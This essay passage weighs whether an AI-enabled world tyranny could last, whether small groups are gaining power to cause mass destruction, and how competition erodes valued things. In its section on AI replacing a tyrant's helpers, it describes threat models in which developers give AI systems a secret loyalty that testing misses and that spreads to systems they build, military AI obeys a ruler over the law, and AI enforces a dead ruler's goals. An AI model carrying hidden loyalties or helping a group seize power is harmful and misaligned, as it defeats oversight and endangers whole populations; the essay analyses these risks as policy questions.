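An American law would not apply to a laboratory in another country. To cover foreign laboratories, governments would need something like Somin's agreement among a few large powers, which may work better for AI than for most dangerous technologies. The most advanced models require huge data centers, and only a few companies can make the chips. While that remains true, a small number of governments could control most advanced AI development without watching everyone on Earth. If people learn to build equally dangerous models with ordinary computers, Somin's agreement will fail for the same reason it would fail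 against homemade bombs.

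## Would a world tyranny last?

Governments that controlled the most advanced AI could use it to prevent disasters, but they could also use it to stay in power. Caplan's case against world government depends on this danger, because he thinks a tyranny without foreign rivals could last a thousand years or more. No tyranny has ever ruled the world, so the closest evidence comes from dictatorships in single countries.

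### How long dictatorships last

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), dated the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as the rules, written or not, that determine which group a country's leaders come from, so one regime can outlive many leaders. On average, a dictator held office for about seven years before someone ousted him, and regimes lasted about twice as long. About 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

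About 13 percent of military dictatorships failed each year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies. The table applies those rates, and two much lower ones, to a regime whose risk of failure never changes.

| Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (military dictatorships) | about one in a million | practically none |
| 2% (monarchies) | 13% | about one in 600 million |
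| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Even a monarchy would need a yearly risk of ending twenty times lower to have a reasonable chance of lasting a thousand years. But a few regimes could be much more durable than average. If one regime in a hundred had a yearly risk of only 0.1 percent, nobody could identify it from 65 years of data.

These regimes also had neighbors, which a world government would not. But many regimes end without help from abroad. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016, reports that regimes most often end through coups and changes guided by their own rulers. A world government would still face both. Foreign examples may have persuaded some of these insiders to act, as Caplan thinks they persuaded Gorbachev, but an ambitious general can want the ruler's job whatever is happening in other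 countries.

### What happens when a dictator dies

Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes softened mainly because their leaders died and less committed people replaced them. Kendall-Taylor's finding that a death in office rarely ends a regime is based on 79 autocrats who died of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. She and Erica Frantz report in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* that the regime was still in place a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. After other kinds of exit, such as coups and revolts, the figures were 43 and 32 percent.

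A ruler who dies naturally in office has usually outlasted his enemies, and the officials around him want to keep their privileges, so they have good reason to agree on a successor. Regimes with a strong party or a politically active military were the least likely to collapse when the leader died. Only 6 percent did, compared with 22 percent of highly personal dictatorships.

Suppose a world government had that 6 percent risk at each succession and no other risks. If its leaders ruled for 16 years each, the average for autocrats who die in office, it would have about a 2 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If medicine let each leader rule for a century, there would be only ten successions and the chance would rise to 54 percent, which supports Caplan's fear of life extension. Even with century-long rule, a highly personal dictatorship would have only an 8 percent chance.

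But a regime can survive and become much less cruel, as the Soviet and Chinese regimes did. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) offers some evidence on how common this is. It examines 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, between 1992 and 2019. When a leader who had ruled for at least twenty years left office, the same regime continued in 45 percent of cases, a new autocracy replaced it in 31 percent, and democracy followed in 24 percent. Yet repression tended to ease over the next five years, especially after a long personal dictatorship.

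Some of this easing may be a return to normal, because dictators tend to become more repressive toward the end of their rule. Successors can also tighten repression again, as Brezhnev did after replacing Khrushchev in the Soviet Union. And most of these leaders were ordinary dictators, not totalitarian ones.

Jones and Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2004) supports Caplan's assumption that individual rulers make a large difference. They compared economic growth before and after leaders died in office, since the timing of such deaths is close to random. Growth changed most in autocracies and tended to improve after an autocrat died.

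Together these studies support the claim that succession is when a harsh regime is likely to soften, but not that it usually brings freedom. They also do not show whether new leaders relented because they had seen freer countries, which is the part of Caplan's argument that distinguishes a world government from other regimes.

### North Korea's heirs

North Korea has had two successions without the softening that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao. Kim Il-sung founded the state in 1948 and ruled until he died in 1994. His son ruled until 2011, and his grandson, Kim Jong-un, has ruled since then.

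Most dictators avoid naming an heir because the heir may become a rival. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give the example of Nursultan Nazarbayev, who stepped down as president of Kazakhstan in 2019. He chose his successor and kept much of his power as head of the Security Council. In January 2022, during mass protests, the successor forced him out of that post and arrested his allies.

A child is a safer successor, at least while too young to build a following. An heir who owes everything to the family also has little to gain from denouncing its crimes the way Khrushchev denounced Stalin's. According to AsiaOne's *South Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong-un has a son* (2026), South Korea's intelligence agency considers Kim's teenage daughter his likely heir and thinks that a son, if he has one, is in no position to succeed him.

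North Korea fits Caplan's claim that isolation can prolong a tyranny, but it is hard to reconcile with his explanation of why tyrannies soften. Kim Jong-un reportedly went to school in Switzerland and saw how people live in a rich democracy, yet he kept the system. He may have a good reason, because South Korea is freer and much richer, and a ruler in the North who relaxed control might lose his country altogether. East Germany opened its border in November 1989 and ceased to exist less than a year later. Foreign competition can therefore make a dictator harsher, and a world tyranny would at least not face that pressure.

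North Korea is also less isolated than it seems. The same intelligence agency estimates that the country has sent around 200,000 workers to China and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026). A world government would have no foreign country to support it.

### How AI could replace the people a tyrant needs

Every dictator so far has depended on other people to fire on crowds, inform on colleagues and keep the regime going after his death. Of the leaders studied in *After Putin* who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31 percent died in office, revolts removed 24 percent, and coups removed 10 percent. Mass protests succeed mainly when the security forces refuse to protect the ruler. In its 2024 overview, 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could deal with resistance at home, foreign enemies and succession.

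Loyal machines could take the place of soldiers who might refuse an order. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, describes three ways a small group might use them to stage a coup:

- A government could train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law.
- A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty that ordinary testing fails to detect, and they might pass it on to the systems they help to build.
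- A group with much better hackers could take over other people's military systems or switch them off.

In the past, a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of the way. With AI, plotters might need even fewer people. Hadshar adds that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective once machines did most of the work as well as the fighting.

AI could also help a regime find the private skeptics who, in Caplan's account, undid Soviet communism. If 20 of a ruling party's 1,000 senior officials were secret doubters, a lie detector that judged nine people in ten correctly would flag 18 of the doubters and 98 loyal officials. So many false alarms would be a serious problem for surveillance in a free country, where a court could not convict anyone on such evidence. They would hardly matter to a tyrant, who could bar all 116 from promotion and still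 have 884 candidates, only two of them doubters. The chance that a randomly chosen successor was a doubter would fall from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent.

Replacing the heir is harder. Kim Il-sung tried to put off the need for one by funding longevity research and receiving blood transfusions from young Koreans, according to 80,000 Hours, but he died at 82. A ruler could instead leave an AI in control of his army and police, with instructions to pursue his goals. Unlike Nazarbayev's successor, the AI would not have to hold power before the ruler died.

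Computers can preserve such instructions extremely well. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of a file and regularly corrects any bit that differs from the other two copies. If each bit has a one in a million chance of changing between checks, the correction fails for a given bit only when it changes in at least two copies, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. In *AGI and Lock-In*, the fullest study that 80,000 Hours knows of, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AI as capable as people could pursue almost any fixed goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

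Preserving a goal is easier than applying it, however. Someone or something has to decide what "protect the revolution" requires in situations its author never imagined, and small changes of interpretation could add up much as they do among human heirs. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, concedes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of this point, which had drawn criticism on Hanson's blog, was "pretty hand-wavy."

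### Whether a world government has to come first

If a small group could seize power with machines, it could do so even if no world government existed. Coups hardly ever happen in mature democracies because they require many people to cooperate, but AI could remove that obstacle. One country or company might then try to overpower the others.

One country might also outgrow the rest. If a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grew by 30 percent a year because of AI while everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined in about five years, and 99 percent of world output in about 24. Hadshar thinks this is possible but would take a very well-coordinated effort. The country would have to keep its technology from spreading for most of that time, but Hanson expects competitors to copy most innovations quickly.

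Caplan's figure of 0.1 percent is for a world that keeps all its countries. It therefore excludes most conquests, because a conqueror who absorbed other countries would reduce their number.

A tyranny could also last in a single large country, which 80,000 Hours counts as another route to stable totalitarianism. Caplan would expect its officials to notice that life was better abroad and lose faith in the regime. But if AI chose the officials and enforced the founder's goals, their loss of faith might not matter.

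80,000 Hours estimated the overall risk for the next century by multiplying three guesses. It gave a 25 percent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that somebody will then try it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent

Even if the technology were certain to arrive, the result would be only about 1.3 percent. The most important guess is therefore the 5 percent chance of success, which is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. Hadshar's later profile for the same organization ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, though it covers rule by any tiny group, including a fairly kind one.

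The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, doubts that Hitler or Stalin had the means to create a truly lasting regime, but thinks automated monitoring could provide those means. Encrypted messages and the internet also help rebels, so he sees only a "credible chance" that technology will favor control.

### What could still bring it down

A regime run by machines would still have factions if several people shared control of them. Replacing a million soldiers with software would also leave a plotter far fewer people to win over. If three people hold the passwords that control the army, those three can stage a coup. A new tyrant might be no better than the last, but each change of ruler would give the regime another chance to soften. The machines might also refuse to hand power to anyone, and Hadshar thinks fear of this could discourage some people from attempting a takeover.

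Economic decay could hurt even a world tyranny with no rivals to overtake it. A state that relies on AI to watch and police everyone needs working chip factories, power plants and spare parts. If it became as rigid as Hanson expects an old world government to become, it might lose the ability to maintain its surveillance and policing systems. That loss would take longer if the machines could repair themselves.

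An evolutionary psychologist raises a different objection in *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* As long as people reproduce, he argues, natural selection will favor those who are better at evading their oppressors, while the values of the ruling families drift. An AI ruler with fixed values would eventually fall behind its subjects' new ways of evading it. If its values could change, its tyranny would not be permanent either.

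The argument is stronger against a permanent tyranny than against a very long one. A thousand years is only about 40 human generations, and a regime that kills rebels might make the population more docile instead. One reader replied that the government could control reproduction, and that animals' bodies have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years. An AI could also change its methods while keeping the same goal, just as a chess program can learn new openings while still aiming for checkmate.

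A world tyranny would also face disasters that no ruler had foreseen. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep its yearly risk of collapse no higher than about one in 1.4 million, while one in 1,400 would be enough for a thousand years. Keeping copies of an AI in many places could protect it from an earthquake or a fire, but not from a mistake that every copy shared. A tyranny that lasts for centuries is therefore much more plausible than one that lasts forever.

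### Can global institutions prevent tyranny?

People who favor stronger global institutions can reply to Caplan that rivalry between powers could also lead to world tyranny. If the first power to build sufficiently advanced AI could dominate the others, each would have a reason to hurry. Suppose five such powers each have a 2 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead and using it to impose a world tyranny. The total risk is then nearly 10 percent. If shared inspections cut each power's chance to 0.5 percent, the total would fall to about 2.5 percent. The inspections would be worthwhile as long as they created less than about seven percentage points of new risk.

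Caplan's estimate for a world with one government is 25 percent, far too high to pass this test. But an inspection agency without an army or the power to tax has much less power than a world government. 80,000 Hours suggests shared institutions that monitor where people are developing advanced AI, perhaps with a way to shut down dangerous systems remotely. It also recommends finding out which risks countries can handle alone, and making any global rules as unintrusive as possible.

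The weak part of this plan is the shutdown power, because an agency that could switch off every data center except its own would have the advantage it was supposed to deny to others. Requiring several regions to approve each shutdown would help, if none could override the rest. Hadshar sees the same problem inside countries, where government oversight can stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. She suggests giving several independent bodies, such as legislatures and auditors, access to the best AI.

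The democratic world government that Bostrom suggested as a safeguard against tyranny would need stronger protection. Constitutions work partly because officials and soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and AI might replace them. Engineers could train the AI to follow the law instead of the president, as Hadshar proposes. If AI reliably enforced a constitution, a tyrant might find it very hard to overturn, but its mistakes could be equally hard to correct unless later generations kept the power to amend it.

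Caplan's side would have a weaker case if one country or company built a lead in AI that its rivals could not copy, because separate countries would then offer little protection. Their case would also be weaker if a powerful inspection agency kept to a narrow task for several decades. Supporters of global institutions should become more cautious if such agencies regularly acquired new powers or if one government took control of them.

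Political scientists could test the argument about succession sooner by comparing how much repression eases after a dictator's death in closed and open countries. If it eases just as much in closed countries, new leaders don't need a foreign example to relent, and a world tyranny with human rulers would probably soften too. If it eases only in open countries, Caplan's fear of a world with no freer country to serve as an example would be much better founded.

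## Is mass destruction becoming easier for small groups?

If a world tyranny could last for centuries, people should risk one only to escape something about as bad. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, thinks technology may eventually force that choice. Huemer is an anarchist whose earlier book argued that people could live well without any state, so he is an unlikely person to defend constant surveillance. He presented the argument as one he found hard to answer, and asked his readers for a way out. It has five steps:

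- Extinction would be an enormous loss, because it would also prevent all future lives.
- Advancing technology lets people do more with less money, time and skill, and people can turn almost any technology to harmful ends.
- If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply.
- Among billions of people, at least one will want to.
- Neither bans on particular technologies nor defenses will reliably stop that person, so everyone may have to live under close monitoring, government officials above all.

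Huemer supports the first step with a calculation. If humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, 100 trillion people have yet to live. Even a one in a million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Someone who cares less about future people can still accept the rest of the argument, since the deaths of eight billion people would be bad enough.

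The fourth step is hard to dispute because, as with Bostrom's "easy nukes," even a very rare motive matters once billions of people can act on it. Huemer told a reader he was nearly certain that humanity would be gone within a year if every individual had a weapon that could destroy it. He expected people to survive far longer if only the largest governments had it, because a large group hardly ever agrees to kill everyone, including itself.

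That leaves two things to argue about: whether technology is really heading toward such weapons, and whether defenses could stop them.

### What weapons can do and what one person can do

Many people think small groups are becoming more dangerous. Myhrvold (2013), a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that a handful of people, perhaps even one, could now kill millions or billions. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) discussed Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has declined, but warned that a single attacker can do more damage than ever. Hanson was skeptical, writing in 2018 that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking.

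The Incidental Economist's *Exponential growth in weapons lethality and the possibility of civic life* describes a comparison of land weapons since the year 1300 by Alexander Kott, a US Army researcher. He measured roughly the energy that a weapon's projectiles carry per second, divided by the weapon's weight. In the modern era this figure has doubled about every thirty years, or increased sixteenfold in 120 years.

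Anders Sandberg, whom Hanson quotes, used an older measure, the Theoretical Lethality Index. The military historian Trevor Dupuy and his colleagues developed it in the early 1960s, and a report they wrote for the Army, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), covers 18 major advances from the Macedonian pike to the atomic bomb. The Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016) explains that the index multiplies five factors:

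lethality = rate of fire × targets per strike × range × accuracy × reliability

An early twentieth-century semi-automatic rifle scores nearly five times as high as a mid-nineteenth-century muzzle-loader, and a Second World War machine gun scores almost fifty times as high.

The index assumes ideal conditions and unlimited ammunition. It leaves out the weapon's price, the people needed to operate it, and anything the targets do to protect themselves. Armies responded to deadlier weapons by spreading out. The area that 100,000 soldiers occupy grew 4,000-fold between antiquity and the late twentieth century, and average casualty rates in land battles have fallen since the seventeenth century, despite a rise in the early and mid-nineteenth century. But a crowd at a concert cannot spread out like an army, so the fall in battle casualties is little reason to think civilians are safer.

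Sandberg found that the index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. When he divided it by cost, however, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon scored about the same. He added that the heavier weapons need large support teams. He found no strong trend in how much damage small actors can do.

Cost per unit of lethality matters to a group that has to buy its weapons, but one of Hanson's readers replied that thieves don't pay and that the Soviet collapse had left many nuclear weapons poorly guarded. Price also may not be the main obstacle to nuclear terrorism. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that a modern American bomb costs only about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power, although the project that built the first bombs cost more than $20 billion in today's money. Small groups lack nuclear weapons mainly because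 the material is hard to make and governments control it.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made a bolder claim in 2012. In The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, he argues that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Weapons experts told him the limit was several hundred, and he found no rampage killer who had killed more than a hundred. (An arsonist killed 192 people on the subway in Daegu, South Korea, in 2003, but that still fits the experts' limit.)

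Kelly suspects the same is true of teams. The 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and its atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or at most about three per employee.

These ratios are not comparable, because Kelly counts the people who built the bombs but not the people who built the airliners. The bomber over Hiroshima had a crew of 12, and its bomb killed at least 70,000 people, or nearly 6,000 for each man on board. Whether to count the builders depends on whether a small group can get hold of something a large organization has made.

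Kelly's explanation is more convincing than his numbers. He argues that killing more people takes more helpers, and that each additional helper may object. The Army study likewise found that major advances in weapons increasingly came from teams.

### What past attacks can tell us

Deaths from terrorism do not show small groups becoming steadily more destructive. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 incidents in 2025, or fewer than two people per incident. Both totals were the lowest since 2007. Deaths in Western countries rose by 280 percent, but only to 57. Vision of Humanity's page on the same index (2026) reports that lone attackers have carried out 93 percent of fatal attacks in the West since 2021. Lone attackers are therefore common there but rarely kill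 many people.

Averages can hide rare disasters, and Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, looked at the largest attacks instead. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the chance that one killed more than *x* was roughly:

(x / 10)^(−1.4)

An attack ten times as deadly is therefore about 25 times as rare, and about one in 3,000 of these attacks would be as deadly as September 11. They put the chance of at least one such attack during the four decades at between 11 and 35 percent, so September 11 was not an outlier. The pattern held throughout the period and across different types of conventional weapon.

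If the same formula held for attacks of any size, only about one in 200 billion would kill 15 percent of the world's people, which is Bostrom's threshold for devastation. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* also describes astronomically low estimates from fitting many kinds of curve to past deaths from terrorism and war.

Hanson used the exponent of 1.4 in his 2008 chapter on catastrophes and concluded that terrorism was only somewhat worrying. War, with an exponent of 0.41, was much worse. With each doubling in the size of attacks, their share of expected deaths falls by about a quarter, but with each doubling in the size of wars, their share rises by half. If the past is a good guide, people should worry more about governments than about terrorists, which suits the libertarian case.

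Huemer, however, argues that the future will differ from the past. Suppose a new kind of weapon brought a one in a thousand chance each year of killing a billion people. It would add a million expected deaths a year, about 180 times the death toll of terrorism in 2025. Yet there would be an even chance that nobody would use it for almost 700 years, and the statistics might keep improving until someone did.

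A reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out that past data could also mislead because people can only collect statistics in a world that has survived. The record would look reassuring even if survival had been lucky. This is true of extinction, but it cannot explain the absence of smaller disasters. Many people would have survived to record an attack that killed a million, and no small group has carried one out. The absence of such attacks is evidence about the weapons available so far, but not about weapons that nobody has invented yet.

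Nielsen argues that chance explores very few of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand a danger can produce it deliberately. He imagines a planet covered in grains of magnesium, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and someone who worked out the chemistry might start a fire that consumed the surface, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. By the same reasoning, four billion years without such an accident on Earth are only weak evidence that people could not cause one.

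### Who would want to destroy everyone

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that at least a few individuals want to exterminate humanity. Groups with this goal are harder to form, because nearly all the members have to share it and few ideologies call for it. The most likely candidates are cults that want to destroy a corrupt world to make way for a better one, environmentalists who see people as a disease, and people who believe that reducing suffering is all that matters morally.

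The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to start an apocalyptic war. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that such groups have wanted to cause far more destruction than they could, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to end humanity in the near to medium term.

The need for accomplices may be the best protection we have. Suppose one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, would destroy humanity if they could. If a plot takes five people, and each person a plotter approaches has a 10 percent chance of joining, only one plotter in 10,000 will recruit four in a row. The expected number of complete teams worldwide would then be 0.08. If a machine could replace the other four members, all 800 people could act alone. The danger would grow 10,000-fold without any weapon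 becoming deadlier, and Sandberg's index would not change.

Monitoring everyone might also increase the number of people who want destruction. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule produces many such people. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

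A novel is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo arose in a democracy. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, so doubling the number probably would not add much. Ćirković's other proposal is to map which technologies lead to which, so that researchers can anticipate the dangerous ones and avoid them. This would answer Huemer's objection to targeted bans if it worked, but a detailed map could also help someone looking for a weapon.

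### What AI has changed so far

When Kelly updated his essay for AI, he accepted that a machine might one day replace a villain's helpers, but he expected the rest of society to use the same machines to stop the villain. Researchers have begun to measure, mostly in biology, how much AI helps people who lack the necessary skills.

AI does very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). AI also helps beginners solve biology problems at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with only the internet answered about 5 percent of questions correctly, while those who also had AI answered more than 17 percent correctly. AI made no clear difference on one test that asked for long answers about virology.

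In a real laboratory, however, novices did not clearly benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The novices had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the other group. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, adds that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures, although its overall advantage was not statistically significant.

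So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large benefit. Even if ten people had finished with AI and five without it, the difference would not have been significant.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. This could explain the trial's result, as could a need for laboratory skills that people can learn only by practice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial may already be out of date. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

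In tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that AI models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). In the same month, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

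AI could help experts as well as novices. CBS News (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that there were five cases, and that Anthropic acted voluntarily because no law required it to. Research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose, so these cases do not prove that there were five weapons programs. But if AI lets one expert do the work of several, an attacker needs fewer accomplices, and a trial with beginners would not detect that.

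All of this is far from a world in which anyone can kill everyone. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

AI may help cyberattackers sooner than attackers who need a laboratory. In June 2026, the American government blocked foreign access to two models because it was worried about AI's ability to find security flaws. Still, few cyberattacks kill anyone directly, and software companies can use the same models to find flaws first. They can then send repairs to millions of computers at almost no cost, though owners often delay installing them. Physical attacks may change more slowly. *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) predicts that AI and better robots will let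 smaller and smaller groups carry out targeted violence from a distance. That would make assassination easier, but killing millions of people one at a time would still take an enormous number of machines.

### Defense without watching everyone

Huemer doubts that defenses can save a free society, because people cannot prepare for weapons nobody has thought of, and because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He writes that during the Cold War, the American defense secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile defense, the United States would build more missiles, which cost less than the defense.

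One of Huemer's readers complained that his book on anarchism had relied on defense being cheaper than attack. Both claims could be true, since a country can be hard to conquer and easy to destroy. But missiles are a poor guide to germs, because some defenses work against germs that nobody has identified. If each infected person would infect *R* others, a defense ends the outbreak when it prevents more than this share of infections:

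1 − 1/R

If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, defenders must prevent about 67 percent of infections to keep an outbreak from growing. Good masks and clean indoor air might achieve that even if nobody had identified the germ. If each person would infect fifteen others, the figure rises to 93 percent, which would be much harder to reach. Defenders would also need to notice the outbreak and have the equipment ready.

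Several weak defenses can add up to a strong one. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a plan with nine layers of defense. If each layer stopped only 30 percent of attackers, and the layers failed independently, an attacker's chance of getting past all nine would be 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent. Cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker, but other countries would have to deter a government that wanted a bioweapon.

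Nielsen also thinks an invention's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is less of a threat to a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire department. For most of his life he assumed that we live in a "friendly world," his term for one in which no technology will make extinction nearly inevitable, even without much stronger government. He now doubts this, and like Bostrom, he wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones.

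Markets will probably not produce enough protection on their own, because much of it is a public good. A libertarian who relies on defense instead of surveillance therefore has to accept some taxes and subsidies, or find private donors. Nielsen, for example, suggests taxing technologies that impose risks on others. Still, a government can buy masks without monitoring what people are planning.

Some kinds of monitoring are also much less intrusive than Bostrom's wearable cameras. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, discusses the need for disease surveillance that keeps up with AI. Such surveillance looks for germs and does not need to track what each person does. Another of Huemer's readers suggested monitoring dangerous machines instead of people. Huemer replied that people would disable the security software. Some would, but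 disabling it takes skill, and the police could be alerted when a machine stopped reporting.

Nielsen goes further and asks whether people could design surveillance with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty. He notes that Apple knows more about him than the East German secret police knew about a typical citizen, yet seems to have done little harm with the information. He thinks independent oversight and competition could prevent many abuses. But Apple has no police force, and its customers can leave. A commenter on *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny* objected that a system monitoring everyone has little accountability. Several agencies could monitor one another, but someone would still have to decide what they may look for.

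### When decentralization would stop being safer

Decentralization becomes too dangerous with far fewer potential destroyers than the eight billion Huemer imagines. Caplan's own numbers imply a much lower limit. If those numbers reflect the full effect of a merger, and a lasting tyranny would be as bad as extinction, uniting all countries is worth the risk only if it cuts the chance of extinction over a thousand years by more than 24.9 percentage points. A world government that stopped every small group would achieve that reduction once small groups posed an extinction risk of about 0.029 percent a year.

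The table shows how many people would have to be able to destroy humanity for the risk to reach that level, and the corresponding number if the tyranny is only a tenth as bad as extinction.

| Yearly chance that each person uses the means | Tyranny as bad as extinction | Tyranny a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2,900 people | 250 people |
| 1 in 100 million | 29,000 people | 2,500 people |
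| 1 in a billion | 290,000 people | 25,000 people |

Good defenses would raise these limits. If they stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, every number in the table would be a hundred times larger. The limits would be lower if a merger caused only part of the risk that Caplan associates with a single country, and higher if the world government often failed to catch attackers.

A decentralized order could also break down well before anyone could kill everybody. The Nautilus article *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* argues that if anyone can attack anyone else from anywhere, states can no longer keep the peace between people. Private law would have the same trouble, since arbitrators can do little to an attacker they cannot identify.

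If Kallenborn and Ackerman are right about what terrorists can do, hardly anyone outside governments could destroy humanity today, and decentralization is still well within Caplan's limits. But if a method for destroying humanity ever became part of an ordinary scientific education, a few years' graduates might outnumber the 29,000 people in the table.

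## Does competition destroy what people value?

A world of many independent powers could avoid both tyranny and homemade weapons of mass destruction and still become a place almost nobody wanted. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition might gradually remove everything that makes life worth living, even as technology and wealth grow.

### What competition might select against

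In Bostrom's first scenario, minds that run as software save money by hiring specialist programs. They outsource arithmetic first, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Minds that keep doing this work themselves lose ground to those that outsource it. Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only networks of modules that feel nothing, and the society could be enormously rich without anyone in it to enjoy the wealth.

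In the second scenario, workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, love, art and games because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children, but the tastes may not keep helping. Bostrom doubts that song and play would survive as a form of display, like a peacock's tail, which shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it. Software can copy itself without courtship, and an auditor could inspect its abilities directly, just as lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive suits.

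Losing a competition can mean dying out or merely owning a shrinking share of the world. Suppose people who value leisure own 99 percent of all wealth and increase their holdings by 2 percent a year, while people who only work own 1 percent and increase theirs by 3 percent. The workers will own half of everything after about 470 years and 99 percent after about 940. But when the leisure-lovers' share has fallen to half, they will be about 11,000 times richer than when they started. If the law protects their property, they can carry on as before. Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because the workers would use up resources that could have supported better lives. And if land and energy are limited, growth must stop, and a smaller share will eventually mean less in absolute terms.

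People who care about leisure or consciousness could try to pay for it themselves, as they do for other goods in a market. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might fail. More productive competitors might rob them or buy favorable laws. Their values, or their children's, might change. And worthwhile lives in the distant future are a public good, so people would be tempted to free ride.

Bostrom would rather tax the activities that crowd out worthwhile lives and subsidize those lives. In the example, a tax that cut the workers' growth to 2 percent would hold their share at 1 percent for as long as the tax lasted. But a single country that imposed the tax would fall behind countries that didn't, so he concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. He doesn't claim to know that competition is heading toward either scenario, and he warns that a singleton could make permanent oppression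 more likely.

### A thousand fish farms

Competition can also hurt everyone who takes part, including the winners. *Meditations on Moloch*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014), collects examples of this. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm, including the one that produced it, $1 a month. A filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month. If *n* farms have no filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *n* dollars a month and a farm with one earns 700 − *n*.

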